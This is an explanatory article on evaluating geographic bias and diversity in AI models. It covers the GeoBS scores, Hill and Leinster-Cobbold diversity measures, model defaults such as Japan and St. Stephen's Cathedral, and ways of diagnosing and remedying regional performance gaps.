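For the southeast patch, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8), or 0.382. Each patch has a quarter of the images, so the region's score is the average of the four divergences, about 0.148 nats.

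The modifiable areal unit problem remains. The score falls to 0.093 if the evaluator merges the patches into northern and southern halves, and to 0.021 if the halves are western and eastern. Real results also vary with the choice of areas. For one model that classifies satellite images with the help of their coordinates, the global grid score was 20.26 with squares about 32 km wide, 13.87 at 64 km and 6.98 at 159 km.

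The GeoBS software also computes two older scores based on spatial self-information, which measures how surprising a pattern would be if the points were scattered at random. The "unmarked" version uses only the locations to test whether the data are evenly spread, while the "marked" version also uses the model's results to test whether good and bad results each cluster.

### Results for SatMAE, CROMA and GPT-4o

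Wang and colleagues compared two foundation models for satellite images, SatMAE and CROMA, with the general-purpose GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The table gives results for two collections of labelled satellite images, fMoW-Sentinel, which covers the world, and EuroSAT, which covers Europe. Lower scores mean less geographic bias. The versions of SatMAE and CROMA shown had extra training for the task.

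| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Grid score | Ring score | Sector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW-Sentinel | SatMAE | 64.77% | 2.16 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| fMoW-Sentinel | CROMA | 52.67% | 61.47 | 16.79 | 19.94 |
| fMoW-Sentinel | GPT-4o | 5.72% | 3.81 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| EuroSAT | SatMAE | 74.30% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| EuroSAT | CROMA | 97.43% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| EuroSAT | GPT-4o | 44.89% | 2.62 | 1.29 | 0.64 |

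SatMAE had the lowest bias scores on both datasets. CROMA was much more accurate than SatMAE on EuroSAT but had higher bias scores. On fMoW-Sentinel, CROMA was less accurate and far more uneven. Wang and colleagues suggest that some model designs pick up hidden geographic patterns in images more readily than others, but they didn't test this explanation.

CROMA again had much higher bias scores than SatMAE on a third collection, WorldStrat. Those grid scores are hard to interpret because the reported squares are wider than the regions they are supposed to divide.

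### What the GeoBS scores miss

GPT-4o's bias scores on fMoW-Sentinel are close to SatMAE's, but it classified only 5.72% of the images correctly. When a model is wrong nearly everywhere, its accuracy can't vary much from place to place. Someone choosing between the two models by sector score would see almost no difference (0.74 and 0.76), even though SatMAE was right 11 times as often.

Wang and colleagues leave out regions where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because these can make the calculation unstable. The results can therefore omit places where a model fails completely. For example, if a model misclassifies all 100 images around one town, that region is left out. If the developer then improves the model so that it gets ten of those images right, all in the same suburb, the region enters the average and the model's bias score may get worse.

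The published results suggest that these exclusions matter. The unmarked score ignores performance, so it should be the same for every model tested on the same data. But on fMoW-Sentinel it was about 517 for GPT-4o and about 561 for the other models, probably because different regions were left out for different models. If so, their bias scores don't cover quite the same parts of the world.

Patches where every answer is wrong cause a similar problem. If the region has some right answers, the divergence for such a patch is infinite, so the software has to replace the patch's zero accuracy with a small number. At 5.72% accuracy, a patch of ten images would have no right answers more than half the time, so the choice of that number could strongly affect GPT-4o's scores. That choice may also partly explain why many published scores are much larger than the 0.148 in the worked example.

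A score also doesn't show which people are worse off. If the southeast and northwest patches in the example swapped results, the score would still be 0.148, and it would be the same whether the southeast was a wealthy suburb or a refugee camp. Saxena and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier work on fairness and location, which they say seldom checks whether reducing differences between places helps the disadvantaged groups who live there.

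The scores also can't show gaps between distant regions, because they compare each patch only with its own region. For the satellite models, those regions had a radius of about 64 km. If a model were right 90% of the time in every patch in Europe and 30% of the time in every patch in Africa, every regional score and the global score would be zero. Evaluators should therefore publish a map or table of accuracy alongside GeoBS and compare continents separately.

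### Sample sizes and uncertainty

Wang and colleagues chose their settings so that each region had at least 100 points and at least two patches with more than ten points each. These minimums make it possible to compute the scores, but the scores can still be imprecise. If a model is right on six of ten points in a patch, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 31% to 83%.

Comparing two areas directly usually takes more data. An evaluator needs about 80 independent questions per area to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% takes about 290 per area. No existing test has that many questions for most of the world's provinces.

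Similar questions provide less information than their number suggests. If they come in groups of *m*, such as photographs from the same town, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If results for photographs from the same town have a correlation of 0.5, 100 photographs split evenly among ten towns give only about as much information as 18 independent ones. Taking one photograph from each of 100 towns would be far better. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole towns instead of single photographs.

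Even a perfectly fair model will usually get a relative-entropy score above zero, because small patches differ by chance. For right and wrong answers, the expected score is roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats, where K is the number of patches and n is the number of answers in the region. With 100 answers, that is 0.015 for four patches and 0.045 for ten. The example's 0.148 is well above what chance would produce, but a score of 0.03 from ten patches would be no evidence of bias. The formula is unreliable for very small patches, so it is safer to shuffle the answers among the patches many times and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

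Testing several grids separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 40 independent tests at the 1% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33%. Overlapping grids aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. Evaluators can easily correct for the multiple tests by recording the highest score across all the grids for each shuffled map.

Saxena and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with several plausible sets of boundaries and at several scales, and reporting how much the results change. For the World Heritage Sites, this could mean grouping the same sites by country, by UNESCO region and by equal-area grid cell. If Arab sites did badly under all three groupings, the finding would be much harder to dismiss than a single range of 0.43 or 0.133.

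## Measuring the variety of places in a model's output

To find out how varied a chatbot's answers are, an evaluator has to make the same request many times and measure how widely the answers are spread.

### Collecting the answers

*Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* used a method that later studies followed. The evaluator submits the same prompt in many independent sessions, extracts the place from each reply and computes the diversity of the list. Each session has to start with an empty conversation, because a chatbot that has just said "Japan" may name a different country next time if its earlier answer is still in the conversation.

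The study compared two language models from each of three developers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. It used prompts about countries or continents, such as "Describe people in a specific country. Pick one country." GPT-3.5 favoured Japan. Changing what the model had to describe, or the scale of the place, could make the answers more varied. But scores for countries and continents aren't directly comparable, because there are at most seven continents to name.

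The evaluator needs rules for extracting places from a model's replies. "America" and "the United States" should count as one country, and the evaluator has to decide how to count a reply that names three countries or none. These decisions are best made before seeing the results, because they can change which model scores higher.

Every model should also get the same number of sessions, because a model tested more often will tend to show more places. A place with a 1% chance of appearing in any one session has a 74% chance of being absent from 30 sessions, but only a 13% chance of being absent from 200.

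### The Hill number

The effective number of places comes from a formula that ecologists call the Hill number:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here pᵢ is place i's share of the answers. The order, q, controls how much rare places count. Evaluators mostly use three orders:

- At order 0, D is the number of different places, however rarely each appears.
- At order 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so evaluators use the value it approaches, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). This is the exponential of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.
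- At order 2, D is 1/Σ pᵢ². The sum is the probability that two answers drawn at random (with replacement) name the same place.

For example, Janowicz and colleagues got 200 answers from GPT-5.1 for each of two wordings of a prompt. At a temperature of 0.3, every answer was either Japan or Canada, and a third country appeared only when they raised the temperature to 1.0.

| Prompt | Japan | Canada | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
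|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Name a country, please" | 168 | 32 | 2 | 1.55 | 1.37 |
| "Please name a country" | 96 | 104 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

For the first prompt, the shares are 0.84 and 0.16. The entropy is −(0.84 ln 0.84 + 0.16 ln 0.16), or 0.44, and e^0.44 is about 1.55. Order 0 gives the same value for both prompts, because each produced two countries.

Moving one word raised the order-1 score from 1.55 to 2.00, and chance can't plausibly explain a shift that large. An evaluator should therefore test several wordings and report the score for each, along with a score computed from the pooled answers. Pooling captures differences between wordings that averaging the scores would miss. If a model always answered Japan to one wording and Canada to another, each wording would score 1, and so would the average, but people using both wordings would see two countries. For GPT-5.1, the pooled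 score at order 1 is 1.90.

### Discounting similar places

Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, point out that a meadow with ten dramatically different plants seems more diverse than one with ten kinds of grass. The Hill number is the same for both if the shares are the same. The Leinster-Cobbold number, which ecologists have used since 2012, corrects for this:

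D = (Σ pᵢ sᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where sᵢ = Σ zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The similarity zᵢⱼ between places i and j runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and sᵢ is the average similarity between place i and an answer drawn at random. If different places have nothing in common, sᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula gives the Hill number. At order 1, the formula becomes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln sᵢ).

In their Vienna study, Liu and colleagues applied both numbers to pictures of the city. GPT Image 1 drew St. Stephen's Cathedral as the main landmark in 29 of 30 pictures and the Karlskirche, another church, in one. The Hill number at order 1 is 1.16. The two churches have a similarity of 0.25, so the average similarities are:

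- St. Stephen's: 29/30 + 0.25 × 1/30 = 0.975
- Karlskirche: 1/30 + 0.25 × 29/30 = 0.275

The Leinster-Cobbold number is exp(−(29/30) ln 0.975 − (1/30) ln 0.275), or 1.07. It is lower because the one exception was also a church.

Allowing for similarity can never raise the score, because each sᵢ consists of pᵢ plus terms that can't be negative. The Hill number is therefore never smaller than the similarity-adjusted score, although the Vienna study states in one sentence that it always is. The study's charts and the 2026 review by Liu and colleagues show the correct order.

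The harder problem is deciding how similar two places are. Liu and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database that links each landmark to a type, such as "opera house", and each type to broader ones. They scored the similarity of two landmarks as 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of links on the shortest path between them. St. Stephen's and the Karlskirche are three links apart, so their similarity is 1/4.

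Some of the results are odd. The cathedral is as similar to the Danube as to the opera house (0.20). Schönbrunn and the Belvedere, both Baroque palaces with formal gardens, also score only 0.20, while each scores 0.33 with the Hofburg, the former imperial palace in the city centre. These values depend on how Wikidata's volunteers have classified the places.

Every pair of landmarks had a similarity of at least 0.20, which limits how high the diversity can go. Ten landmarks with equal shares and pairwise similarities of 0.20 would have a diversity of about 3.6, and even a thousand would not reach 5. A low Leinster-Cobbold number for Vienna is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the highest possible value.

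An even split no longer gives the highest score once the measure accounts for similarity. Leinster and Meckes give the example of a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt, where the most diverse community would have more newts than either kind of frog. Suppose a chatbot names only Norway, Sweden and Kenya, and the evaluator sets the similarity between Norway and Sweden at 0.8 and between each of them and Kenya at zero. The chatbot would get the highest score by naming Kenya in 47% of its answers and Norway and Sweden in about 26% each. That may be a good way to show readers a wide range of places, but Norwegians could fairly ask why their country should be mentioned less because it has a similar neighbour.

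### Prototypes and defaults

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. The most typical members are prototypes. Psychologists look for prototypes with a task called category production, in which they ask people to list members of a category and note which ones come up most.

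In *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026), Liu, Janowicz and others gave this task to 11 language models, using 297 types of geographic feature from GeoNames, the worldwide database of places. According to Janowicz and colleagues, all 11 models consistently named the San Diego Zoo when asked for a zoo. Ten consistently named the Everglades for a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris for a city. Across the feature types, the answers leaned towards the United States and "the West".

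A model's default answer isn't necessarily its prototype of the category. GPT-5.1's most common answer changed from Japan to Canada when "please" moved to the front of the sentence, but the new word order is unlikely to have made Canada a more typical country. Category production shows which place a model tends to name, and typicality is only one possible reason for that tendency.

*Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (2026) tests typicality more directly. It has ten language model versions rate how typical various city profiles are. The profiles omit the cities' names, so a model can't choose Paris just because the name is common. The study defines a "Default City" only relative to a particular model, task and set of cities, because a typical European city may be unusual worldwide.

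The strength of a default also varies by category. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each. The Sahara made up 99% of replies for a desert, and Everest made up 96% for a mountain. The most common country made up only 31%, which made countries one of the most varied categories. An evaluator who tested only countries would therefore overestimate how varied the models' choices of places are.

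Parikh's percentages combine all the models' answers, so they can hide strong defaults that differ between models. When Janowicz and colleagues asked for a country at temperature 0.7, GPT-4.1's answer was Brazil 190 times out of 200, while GPT-5's was mostly Japan and was Brazil only four times. GPT-4.1's score at order 2 is about 1.1, whatever its other ten answers were. If half of a country's schools used GPT-4.1 and half used GPT-5, the pupils together would see about twice as much variety as either half alone.

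Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, commonly associate a city with its central landmarks. But when Parikh compared the models' answers with lists that people had produced for 20 of the categories, the models' answers were more concentrated in 18. So human habits don't fully account for the concentration, at least for everyday categories.

Asking for a one-word answer can also change the default. When Parikh removed that instruction, most of the strong favourites stayed the same, except in categories whose answers are names. Asked for a painter in one word, the models mostly gave Picasso, but their longer replies most often began with Vincent van Gogh. Many place names have several words, so a one-word limit could easily favour Paris over New York.

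### Default strength and temperature

Janowicz and colleagues propose measuring a default's strength by how far one has to raise the temperature before other answers appear:

strength ∝ min{T > 0 : p(i) > δ for some place i other than the default}

T is the temperature, p(i) is how often the model names place i, and δ is the frequency that another place must exceed to count. Suppose a model's probabilities at temperature 1 are 95% for the San Diego Zoo and 5% for Schönbrunn Zoo in Vienna. If δ is 1%, Schönbrunn's frequency exceeds it at a temperature of about 0.64. If the probabilities were 80% and 20%, it would do so at about 0.30, so the San Diego Zoo would be a weaker default.

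The result depends on δ. Raising it to 5% increases the weaker default's strength from 0.30 to 0.47. The evaluator also needs enough sessions to estimate p(i), because a place with a 1% share would appear only about twice in 200 answers. Janowicz and colleagues offer the definition as a starting point for future work and haven't applied it systematically.

In the 2026 review, Liu and colleagues report that geographic diversity typically rose with temperature in results covering ten models and the 297 feature types. A higher temperature can raise diversity without adding to a model's knowledge. Ignoring the occasional answer of Brazil, GPT-5.1's split of 84% to 16% at temperature 0.3 implies a split of about 62% to 38% at temperature 1, and of more than 99% to less than 1% at 0.1. The same underlying model would therefore have order-1 scores of 1.04 at 0.1, 1.55 at 0.3 and 1.94 at 1.0.

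Comparing two models at different temperatures is therefore misleading, and even using the same setting may not make the comparison fair. Parikh notes that companies hosting models don't all apply the requested temperature in the same way. It is safer to test each model at several temperatures, including the one its users normally get.

A higher temperature can also add mistakes. If someone asks for a landlocked country, more random sampling will produce more countries with coastlines, which will raise the diversity score. Evaluators should remove wrong answers before computing diversity and report how many they removed.

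### Thirty pictures of Vienna

The Vienna study shows how much a diversity score depends on how failures are treated. Liu and colleagues gave the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" to five image models directly, and to GPT-4o, which rewrites the prompt and passes it to GPT Image 1 or its smaller version. They ran 30 sessions for each and identified the landmark in the foreground of each picture. The table shows their counts and the resulting Hill numbers of order 2, calculated both with failures counted as one extra landmark and with failures left out.

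| Model | St. Stephen's | Other Vienna landmarks | No Vienna landmark identified | Failures counted | Failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 2.90 | 1.90 |
| DALL·E 3 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 1.76 | 1.46 |
| GPT Image 1 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 19 | 11 | 0 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 9 | 0 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

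Liu and colleagues report that DALL·E 2 leads when similarity is ignored, but it does so only because they count its ten failures as an extra landmark. The failures included pictures that looked like the cathedrals of Milan and Ulm, and others with garbled words such as "VIEEN". Without the failures, DALL·E 2 falls behind three of the other systems, and GPT Image 1.5, the newest, comes first.

The choice of order can also change which model ranks as more diverse. GPT-4o's pictures featured six different landmarks and GPT Image 1.5's featured four, so GPT-4o scores higher at order 0. It scores lower at order 2 because St. Stephen's appeared in a larger share of its pictures.

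Identifying the main landmark also took judgement. Some of GPT Image 1 Mini's pictures had St. Peter's Church in front of St. Stephen's, and the researchers counted those as St. Peter's. If all eight pictures counted as St. Peter's had been counted as St. Stephen's, the model's score would have dropped from 2.09 to 1.23, not far above GPT Image 1's.

Thirty pictures is also a small sample. GPT Image 1's 29 out of 30 is compatible with a true share from about 83% to over 99%, so small differences between the models mean little.

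### Whether variety is lost between prompt and picture

DALL·E 3 also rewrites prompts. For both DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, the rewritten prompts had higher diversity scores than the pictures, which suggests that the image model narrows the range of landmarks.

But the comparison is imperfect, because the researchers counted the first landmark mentioned in a prompt and the foreground landmark in a picture. The Danube came first in seven of DALL·E 3's prompts and six of GPT-4o's, but it was never the main landmark in a picture. A prompt can easily mention the river first and then describe the cathedral, so a picture that follows it faithfully might count as St. Stephen's. Of the six GPT-4o sessions whose prompts mentioned the Danube first, four produced a picture with St. Stephen's in the foreground.

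Leaving out the prompts that began with the Danube reverses the result. The order-2 score is then about 1.6 for GPT-4o's prompts and 1.96 for its pictures, and about 1.1 and 1.46 for DALL·E 3's. This is a rough check, because the Danube prompts probably mentioned other landmarks later. Listing every landmark in each prompt and picture would show more clearly what gets lost.

### Variety within a country

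An image model can depict many countries and still show each of them in only one way. *GeoDiv* measures the variety within each country. The researchers used four image models to make 160,000 pictures, 250 from each model for every combination of ten objects (such as houses, cars and stoves) and 16 countries. The prompts had the form "a photo of a car in Nigeria".

Language models wrote questions about each thing and a list of possible answers, for example about what a house is made of. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the questions for each picture. On a sample of 240 questions, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 86% of the time. The score for each question is a Hill number at order 1, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

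score = (D − 1) / (K − 1)

K is the number of possible answers. If the pictures show the equivalent of two equally common building materials out of five, the score is 1/4, or 0.25. If the language model had listed ten materials, the same pictures would score 0.11. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same questions than as absolute measures of variety.

On questions about the things themselves, the four models averaged between 0.40 and 0.51. The backgrounds in their images were less varied, averaging 0.31. Real photographs from GeoDE, the collection taken by paid contributors, scored 0.60 for the things and 0.42 for the backgrounds. A score of 1 would require every answer to be equally common, which isn't the case even in the real world, so the photographs are a more sensible target.

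The individual answers are more informative than the averages. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British ones were brick. Across the four models, 77% of pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those in the United States had a paved one. On a scale of affluence from 1 to 5, pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, and those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK averaged 3.53. A diversity score alone would not show these differences, because it would be zero both for a country always shown as rich and for one always shown as poor.

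Written descriptions can be repetitive in the same way. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of 1,000 photographs with texts people wrote for the same pictures. It turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures the texts' average distance from the centre of their group. The distance was 0.734 for the human texts and between 0.391 and 0.418 for the models'. The models' descriptions were also much more positive. Many people probably wrote the human texts, so some of their extra variety may come from differences in style. Still, a reader of the models' versions would get a more uniform and more cheerful impression of the same places.

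### Whether newer models are less varied

Several studies found less variety in newer or stronger models. The 2025 comparison of six language models reports that less advanced models could be more varied than the most advanced ones. In the 2026 review, Liu and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a wider range of places than later GPT models, and conclude that current training methods are likely to produce less geographically diverse models. In GeoDiv, the scores for visual variety fell from 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.45 for version 3 and 0.40 for version 3.5.

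This evidence covers few families of models, and "less advanced" doesn't always mean older. Mistral 7B is smaller than Mistral Large, for example, so a difference between them may come from size. GeoDiv's fourth model, FLUX.1, comes from a different developer, so it isn't evidence of a trend within Stable Diffusion. In the Vienna study, GPT Image 1 produced less varied images than DALL·E 3, but its successor, GPT Image 1.5, produced much more varied images than either.

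Parikh's census covers far more models but measures something slightly different. Each model's score is its average surprisal, which is high when it gives answers that other models rarely give. One extra bit means that the model's answers are, on average, half as common among the others. GPT models' answers became more typical, with scores falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Scores also fell for Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude's fell at first, reaching 1.00 with Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 105 models, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 later scored 1.98. After allowing for differences between larger and smaller versions, Parikh found no overall trend across the models tested.

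A model's answers can be unusual without being varied. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight sessions. This sets it apart from models that output cheddar, but its effective number is exactly 1. A chatbot that always named Bhutan would also look original in the census but get the lowest possible score for geographic diversity.

The variety in weaker models' answers isn't always worth having, either. Phi-4, a small model, had by far the highest surprisal, at 5.30 bits, and 32% of its answers were given by no other model. In a sample of 22 of these answers, 15 were valid and most of the rest didn't belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Phi-4's surprisal dropped by 2 bits when Parikh made it always choose its most likely answer, so much of its originality came from random sampling.

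A decline in variety is therefore common but not inevitable. The exceptions also make it risky to assume a new release has the same defaults as the last. Repeating a fixed set of prompts on each release takes little work and would detect both increases and decreases in variety.

### When a higher score is not better

Suppose one chatbot spreads its answers evenly over ten European capitals and another spreads them evenly over ten capitals from around the world. Both have an effective number of 10. The Leinster-Cobbold number doesn't necessarily distinguish them either, because a similarity based on types of place treats Paris and Nairobi as the same type, just as it does Paris and Rome.

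Basing similarity on distance works better. One formula from Leinster and Meckes sets the similarity to e^(−d), where d is a distance in whatever unit the evaluator chooses. Treat every pair of European capitals as 1,400 km apart and every pair from the worldwide list as 8,000 km apart:

| Distance counted as 1 | Ten European capitals | Ten capitals worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | 1.8 | 8.6 |
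| 10,000 km | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The worldwide list scores higher in both rows, but how much higher depends heavily on the choice of unit. An evaluator can avoid that choice by also computing the ordinary Hill number for continents, which would be 1 for the European list. Neither approach shows whether each place gets a suitable share, because that requires a reference distribution.

The right amount of variety also depends on the request. Someone who asks for the nearest hospital needs one good answer, and varying that answer to improve a chatbot's diversity score would make it less useful. Even for an open question, each user usually sees a single reply. A person who asks once for a city with good museums loses nothing if a million others are also told Paris, as long as Paris suits them. But the cities that are never mentioned lose out, and so do users as a group, because they all learn about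 the same place.

A chatbot could serve both the individual and the group by using what it knows about the user. Suppose it always recommends Nairobi's museums to people in Kenya and Vienna's to people in Austria. An evaluator who gave the same user details in every test would measure an effective number of 1, and one who gave no details might get the same result. The evaluator would have to vary the details and pool the answers to discover that different people hear about different places. They would also have to check that the recommendations suit the request, since a chatbot that always recommended the museums nearest the user's home would score well but be of little use to someone planning a trip abroad.

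## Finding the cause of a gap and choosing a remedy

A test may show that a model recognises fewer houses in Malawi than in Austria, but not whether the developer should collect more photographs, correct the labels or do something else. To find out, an evaluator can change one thing at a time and measure the gap again.

### Changing one thing at a time

To test whether a shortage of local data contributes to the gap, the evaluator trains one copy of the model further on photographs from the region and another on the same number of new photographs from elsewhere. The second copy is a control, because extra training of any kind can raise accuracy. If only the first copy improves, the shortage probably caused part of the gap.

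Outsiders can't retrain most commercial models, but they can look for the cause of a gap by changing the questions. If a chatbot gets questions about a region wrong, they can ask again in the local language, and then with the relevant facts in the prompt. If adding the facts corrects the answers, the chatbot can handle the questions but previously lacked the facts or failed to retrieve them. If the answers are still wrong, it probably has trouble with the language or the reasoning. The added facts shouldn't contain the answer word for word, because the chatbot could then copy it.

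Rescoring the same answers with labels from local people shows how much the gap depends on the test's definitions. If the score falls, there is a real problem that didn't show up under the original labels.

When one place dominates the answers, the evaluator can raise the sampling temperature or ask for a list of 50 places, to see whether the model has encoded others that it doesn't normally output.

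| Pattern | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Few local items in the training data and low accuracy in the region | Sampling bias | Add local items to one copy of the model and items from elsewhere to another |
| Many local items in the training data but low accuracy in the region | Poor learned representation | Retrain only the last layer on local items; if accuracy stays low, the earlier layers probably don't encode the difference |
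| Right answers in English, wrong ones in the local language | Weak language ability | Compare with questions that aren't about any region |
| Wrong answers in both languages | Missing knowledge | Put the facts in the prompt |
| Local people dispute many of the "errors" | The test's definitions | Rescore with local labels |
| One place dominates the answers to an open request | A default | Raise the temperature or ask for a long list |
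| Low accuracy mainly in poor households | Income | Compare households with similar incomes in both regions |

A gap can have several of these causes at once, so the evaluator may want to know how much each one contributes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the drop in a model's performance from one place to another into a part due to different inputs and a part due to similar inputs having different labels. Its example is a model trained to predict employment on data from West Virginia and then applied in Maryland. Economists divide disparities in a similar way with the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out.

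For the Malawian houses, more photographs with the annotators' labels might reduce the first part but would do nothing about the second.

### A worked audit

In an example with invented numbers, a model judges whether each photographed building is a house. It correctly classifies 60% of 100 photographs from one region and 85% of photographs from elsewhere, a gap of 25 points. The evaluator first rescores the answers with labels from people in the region, then adds local images to the training data and tests again.

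| Step | Accuracy in the region | Remaining gap | What the change suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 60% | 25 points | |
| Rescore with local labels | 72% | 13 points | 12 points came from the test's definition of "house" |
| Add local training images | 80% | 5 points | 8 points came from a shortage of local images |

The first 12 points of the gap came from errors in the test. The model was right about those buildings by local standards, so retraining it to fix them would have wasted money. The next 8 points were real failures that new data could fix. The last 5 points remain unexplained and could come from a poor learned representation, darker photographs or chance.

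To check this reading, the evaluator has to rescore the photographs from elsewhere with labels from people who live there, and test the retrained model on those photographs too, in case the 85% also changes. If local people labeled the new training images, some of the 8 points may be due to better labels. To find out, the evaluator would have to train another copy of the model on the same images with the original labels.

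The order of the steps matters as well. Suppose the evaluator also scores the retrained model with the original labels and gets 64%:

| | Original labels | Local labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 60% | 72% |
| Local images added | 64% | 80% |

An evaluator who added the images first would attribute only 4 points to the shortage of images and 16 to the definition, because the two sets of labels classify some buildings differently. Under local labels, the retrained model gains 6 points on buildings where the labels agree and 2 on buildings where they differ. Under the original labels, those 2 points count as new errors, so the gain is 6 − 2 = 4.

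Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with this by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the definition gets (12 + 16)/2 = 14 points and the shortage of images gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6. The evaluator needs four measurements for two possible causes, eight for three and 1,024 for ten, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations when there are many causes.

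The average is a fair summary, but it isn't always the best guide to what to do. If the evaluator has already decided that local labels are right, new images are worth 8 points to people in the region. The average of 6 gives half the weight to a scoring rule the evaluator has rejected.

Zhang and colleagues reweight examples from one place so that they resemble the other place in one respect at a time, instead of retraining the model for each combination. This works only if the kinds of example found in the second place also occur in the first. For example, if none of the European photographs show a thatched roof, reweighting them can't imitate a village full of thatched roofs. The evaluator must also know in advance which variables influence which, because different causes can produce exactly the same drop in performance.

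A sample of 100 photographs may also be too small to show whether the added images helped or whether a gap remains. If the model corrected 14 of its earlier errors and made six new ones, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 12% of the time. A score of 80 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 71% to 87%, so the remaining 5-point gap may be due to chance. The same percentages from 1,000 photographs would be much more convincing.

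### Local data, new wording and bigger models

Adding local data can make a model worse, even on regional tests, if the developer trains too heavily on it. In *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 further on data for Southeast Asia. Its average score on three tests about the region fell from 56.3 to 42.2. They then averaged the weights of the two models, counting the regional model for 10% and the original for 90%. The combined model scored 63.8 on the regional tests, and the score on the worldwide versions also rose slightly, from 63.5 to 64.4.

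Nearly all of the regional gain came from one of the three tests, where the score rose from 41.0 to 61.7. The scores on the other two rose by less than two points. The unblended model scored low on the regional tests, but human raters ranked it about as highly as the blend for Southeast Asia, although they ranked it far below the original model globally. Its low regional scores may therefore partly reflect trouble with the tests' format.

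Rewording a category is easier. Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs, files clay pots and cooler boxes under "refrigerator". In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead described each category by its function, so that "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. When CLIP used these descriptions to search for matching photographs, the gap in recall between richer and poorer households narrowed by a median of 6 points. It narrowed by 11 points with SigLIP 2, a newer model.

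Some of this is levelling down, because CLIP's overall recall fell. When the researchers described a dishwasher as an object that cleans dishes, for example, CLIP also returned pictures of dishes and cutlery. Using the name and function together worked better, improving recall markedly for poorer households and lowering it only slightly for richer ones.

Waiting for a bigger model is less promising. Romanou and colleagues found that larger open-weight models (those anyone can download) were more accurate on questions unrelated to any region, but found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original languages shrank with size. Switching to another existing model may help more. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best average across 91 languages, but another model scored higher in 36 of them. Only eight of those differences were statistically significant. A developer who serves one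 country should test several models on questions from that country.

### Retrieval and web search

If a model lacks facts about a place, search can supply them. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. Google search raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%, while a purpose-built collection of cultural texts raised it only to 62.9%. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee football club.

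Search also made some answers worse. The researchers asked the model to guess people's nationality from a stereotype, such as being "a fighter", and counted only "unsure" as correct. With search, the model chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often. Nine people from each of ten countries also rated stories set in their own country. They didn't find the stories written with search any better informed about their culture, partly because the model sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story.

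Retrieval also makes a model depend on whatever the search returns. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared the news sources that search engines and language models use. They wrote questions about 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine countries, and sent them to Google, Bing and Yahoo and to four language models with web search. They varied the language of the question and the user's location separately. For questions asked in the local language from within the country, only 41.3% of the news outlets search engines returned were domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the language models.

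The models generally used a less diverse set of outlets too. Kerche and colleagues measured this with an effective number of outlets, which falls when the same outlets keep appearing in answers to different questions. For questions in English about a single country, all four models scored lower than the search engines. For local users, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity Sonar scored lower, but Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored higher. The finding about domestic news, by contrast, holds for local users of all four models.

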